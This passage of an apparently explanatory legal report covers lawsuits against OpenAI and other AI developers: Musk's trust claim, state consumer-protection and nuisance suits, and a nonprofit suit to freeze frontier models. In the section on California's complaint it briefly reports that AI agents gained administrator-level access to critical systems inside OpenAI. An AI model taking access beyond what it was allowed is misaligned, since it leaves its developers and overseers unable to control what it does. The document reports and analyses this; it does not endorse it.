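As a former donor, Musk had no general right to enforce the charity's purpose. He argued instead that he had given about $38 million on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public, and that his gifts therefore created a charitable trust. He alleged that Altman and Brockman broke the trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft helped them. By the trial in spring 2026, he had dropped his fraud claims. He wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit as much as $134 billion, and he asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the recapitalization.

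Musk had also named Bonta as a defendant. In early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from many suits in federal court, and argued that Musk had stated no claim against him. The episode shows how hard it is for a private plaintiff to force an attorney general to take up a charity's cause.

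OpenAI answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts. It said he had himself favoured a for-profit company in 2017, provided he controlled it, and that he sued only after founding a competitor. It pointed out that the nonprofit still controlled the business and had become one of the world's richest charities. It also argued that he had waited too long to sue.

Judges have historically decided claims about trusts without juries, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose verdict she was free to reject. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and ruled against him. Musk said he would appeal.

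Musk had three years to bring the trust claim from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach, so he had to show that he had no good reason to suspect one before August 2021. OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary two years before that date, and Musk had written on Twitter in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He said that Altman had reassured him and that he lost faith only in late 2022.

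The verdict for OpenAI left the main question undecided. No court has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, or on whether building a huge commercial business would have breached it. The verdict also did not include a finding that Musk's account of the founding was wrong.

Time limits on lawsuits work better for a theft, which happens on a particular date, than for mission drift, which happens in small steps that are each defensible when the directors take them. A donor who sues at an early step will seem to be complaining about nothing, but one who waits until the whole change is visible may be too late. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over charitable property, much longer than a donor has. Musk's defeat does not bind Bonta, who promised in the 2025 agreement not to object to the recapitalization but reserved all his other rights.

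### California's suit over Hugging Face

In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under laws that also apply to ordinary companies, such as paint manufacturers, rather than under charity law. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the Group as defendants and cites two statutes on its first page. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, meaning a condition that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

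These laws suit the case better than charity law does, and neither requires the defendant to have a mission. To win under charity law, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI's directors breached their duties, and judges would defer to them on technical matters such as how to isolate a test. Under nuisance law, he would have to show that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably endangers the public, whatever its directors intended. The Unfair Competition Law also carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total could quickly become large for a company with a billion users.

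OpenAI's published statements still matter to the part of the case about deception. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Consumer law does not require a company to make such promises, but it lets the state sue a company that makes them if they are false and people are likely to believe them. This gives some published commitments a legal force that the companies making them may not have expected, and the same could apply to a safety framework from Anthropic or Google. It also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

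Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky. Such an order could cover training and internal testing, which the 2025 agreement does not expressly let anyone halt.

The nuisance claim is less certain. Judges developed nuisance law for things like smoke and blocked roads, and they disagree about how far it extends. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld much of a ruling that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses, because they had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. OpenAI may argue that a single accident, since corrected, is not a continuing nuisance. The complaint counters that argument by describing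 further attacks, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Because these laws do not depend on a charitable purpose, officials in other states can use their own versions. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued in June 2026 under consumer protection and nuisance law, and is also trying to hold Altman personally liable. In September he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails set by third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced eight more suits on a single day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble claims that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use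 of social media. At least ten states have now sued OpenAI over its conduct, though only Delaware and California negotiated the conditions on its structure.

Lawsuits may already have had some effect. OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's September request and said it would not resume without additional safeguards, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's own accidents also gave it a reason to pause, so Florida's request was at most part of the reason.

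### Public Citizen's suit to stop frontier development

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX. The nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing. They also want to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports.

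The plaintiffs, led by Irreplaceable Education Fund, use the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful, including letting AI improve itself and developing AGI at all. They therefore treat building AGI as an unlawful means of pursuing any mission. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its evidence from the defendants' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement in its share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. That statement is close to an admission that Anthropic could not compensate its victims, which on Nozick's view means that it needs their consent.

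A private plaintiff can sue under this law only if the practice caused them to lose money or property, a condition California's voters added in 2004. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. In 2023, California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits will have to show that each defendant's conduct caused them a loss and that they did not simply choose to campaign about AI.

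Even if the plaintiffs overcome that obstacle, they are asking one county judge to set a limit for an entire industry. The judge would have to decide what counts as more capable AI, which experts find hard to measure, and could reasonably think that Congress should set any such limit. The order would not bind Chinese developers. The defendants can also argue that a warning about a possible catastrophe does not prove their current work is unlawful.

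The remedy would still solve a problem that no company has solved by itself. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, and rivals that agree to pause together risk an antitrust suit. An injunction would stop all five at once, and they would be obeying a court order rather than conspiring with each other. By contrast, the White House accord on superintelligence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September calls for outside safety checks but has no mandatory timetable or penalties. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims.

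### Who can enforce what

In the table, "any developer" includes those with no stated mission.

| Who can act | What they can enforce | Against whom | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | The charitable purpose and the conditions of October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, and the Group through it | Courts defer to directors on means, and most commercial decisions fall outside the safety rule |
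| OpenAI Foundation | The mission, by replacing directors or halting releases | OpenAI Group | Most of its directors also sit on the Group's board |
| Shareholders with at least 2% | The duty to balance interests | OpenAI Group, while it is unlisted | 2% is worth about $25 billion, and the standard protects directors |
| Shareholders with at least $2 million | The duty to balance interests | Anthropic | The same standard, which also protects directors who favour profit |
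| Donors who can prove a trust or a condition | The terms of their gifts | OpenAI Foundation | Time limits, as Musk found |
| State attorneys general | Consumer protection and nuisance law | Any developer | They must prove deception, danger or another violation, and a broken mission is not enough |
| People and groups that have lost money or property | California's Unfair Competition Law | Any developer doing business there | They must trace their loss to the unlawful practice |
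| Everyone else | Nothing directly | No one | They can only petition an official |
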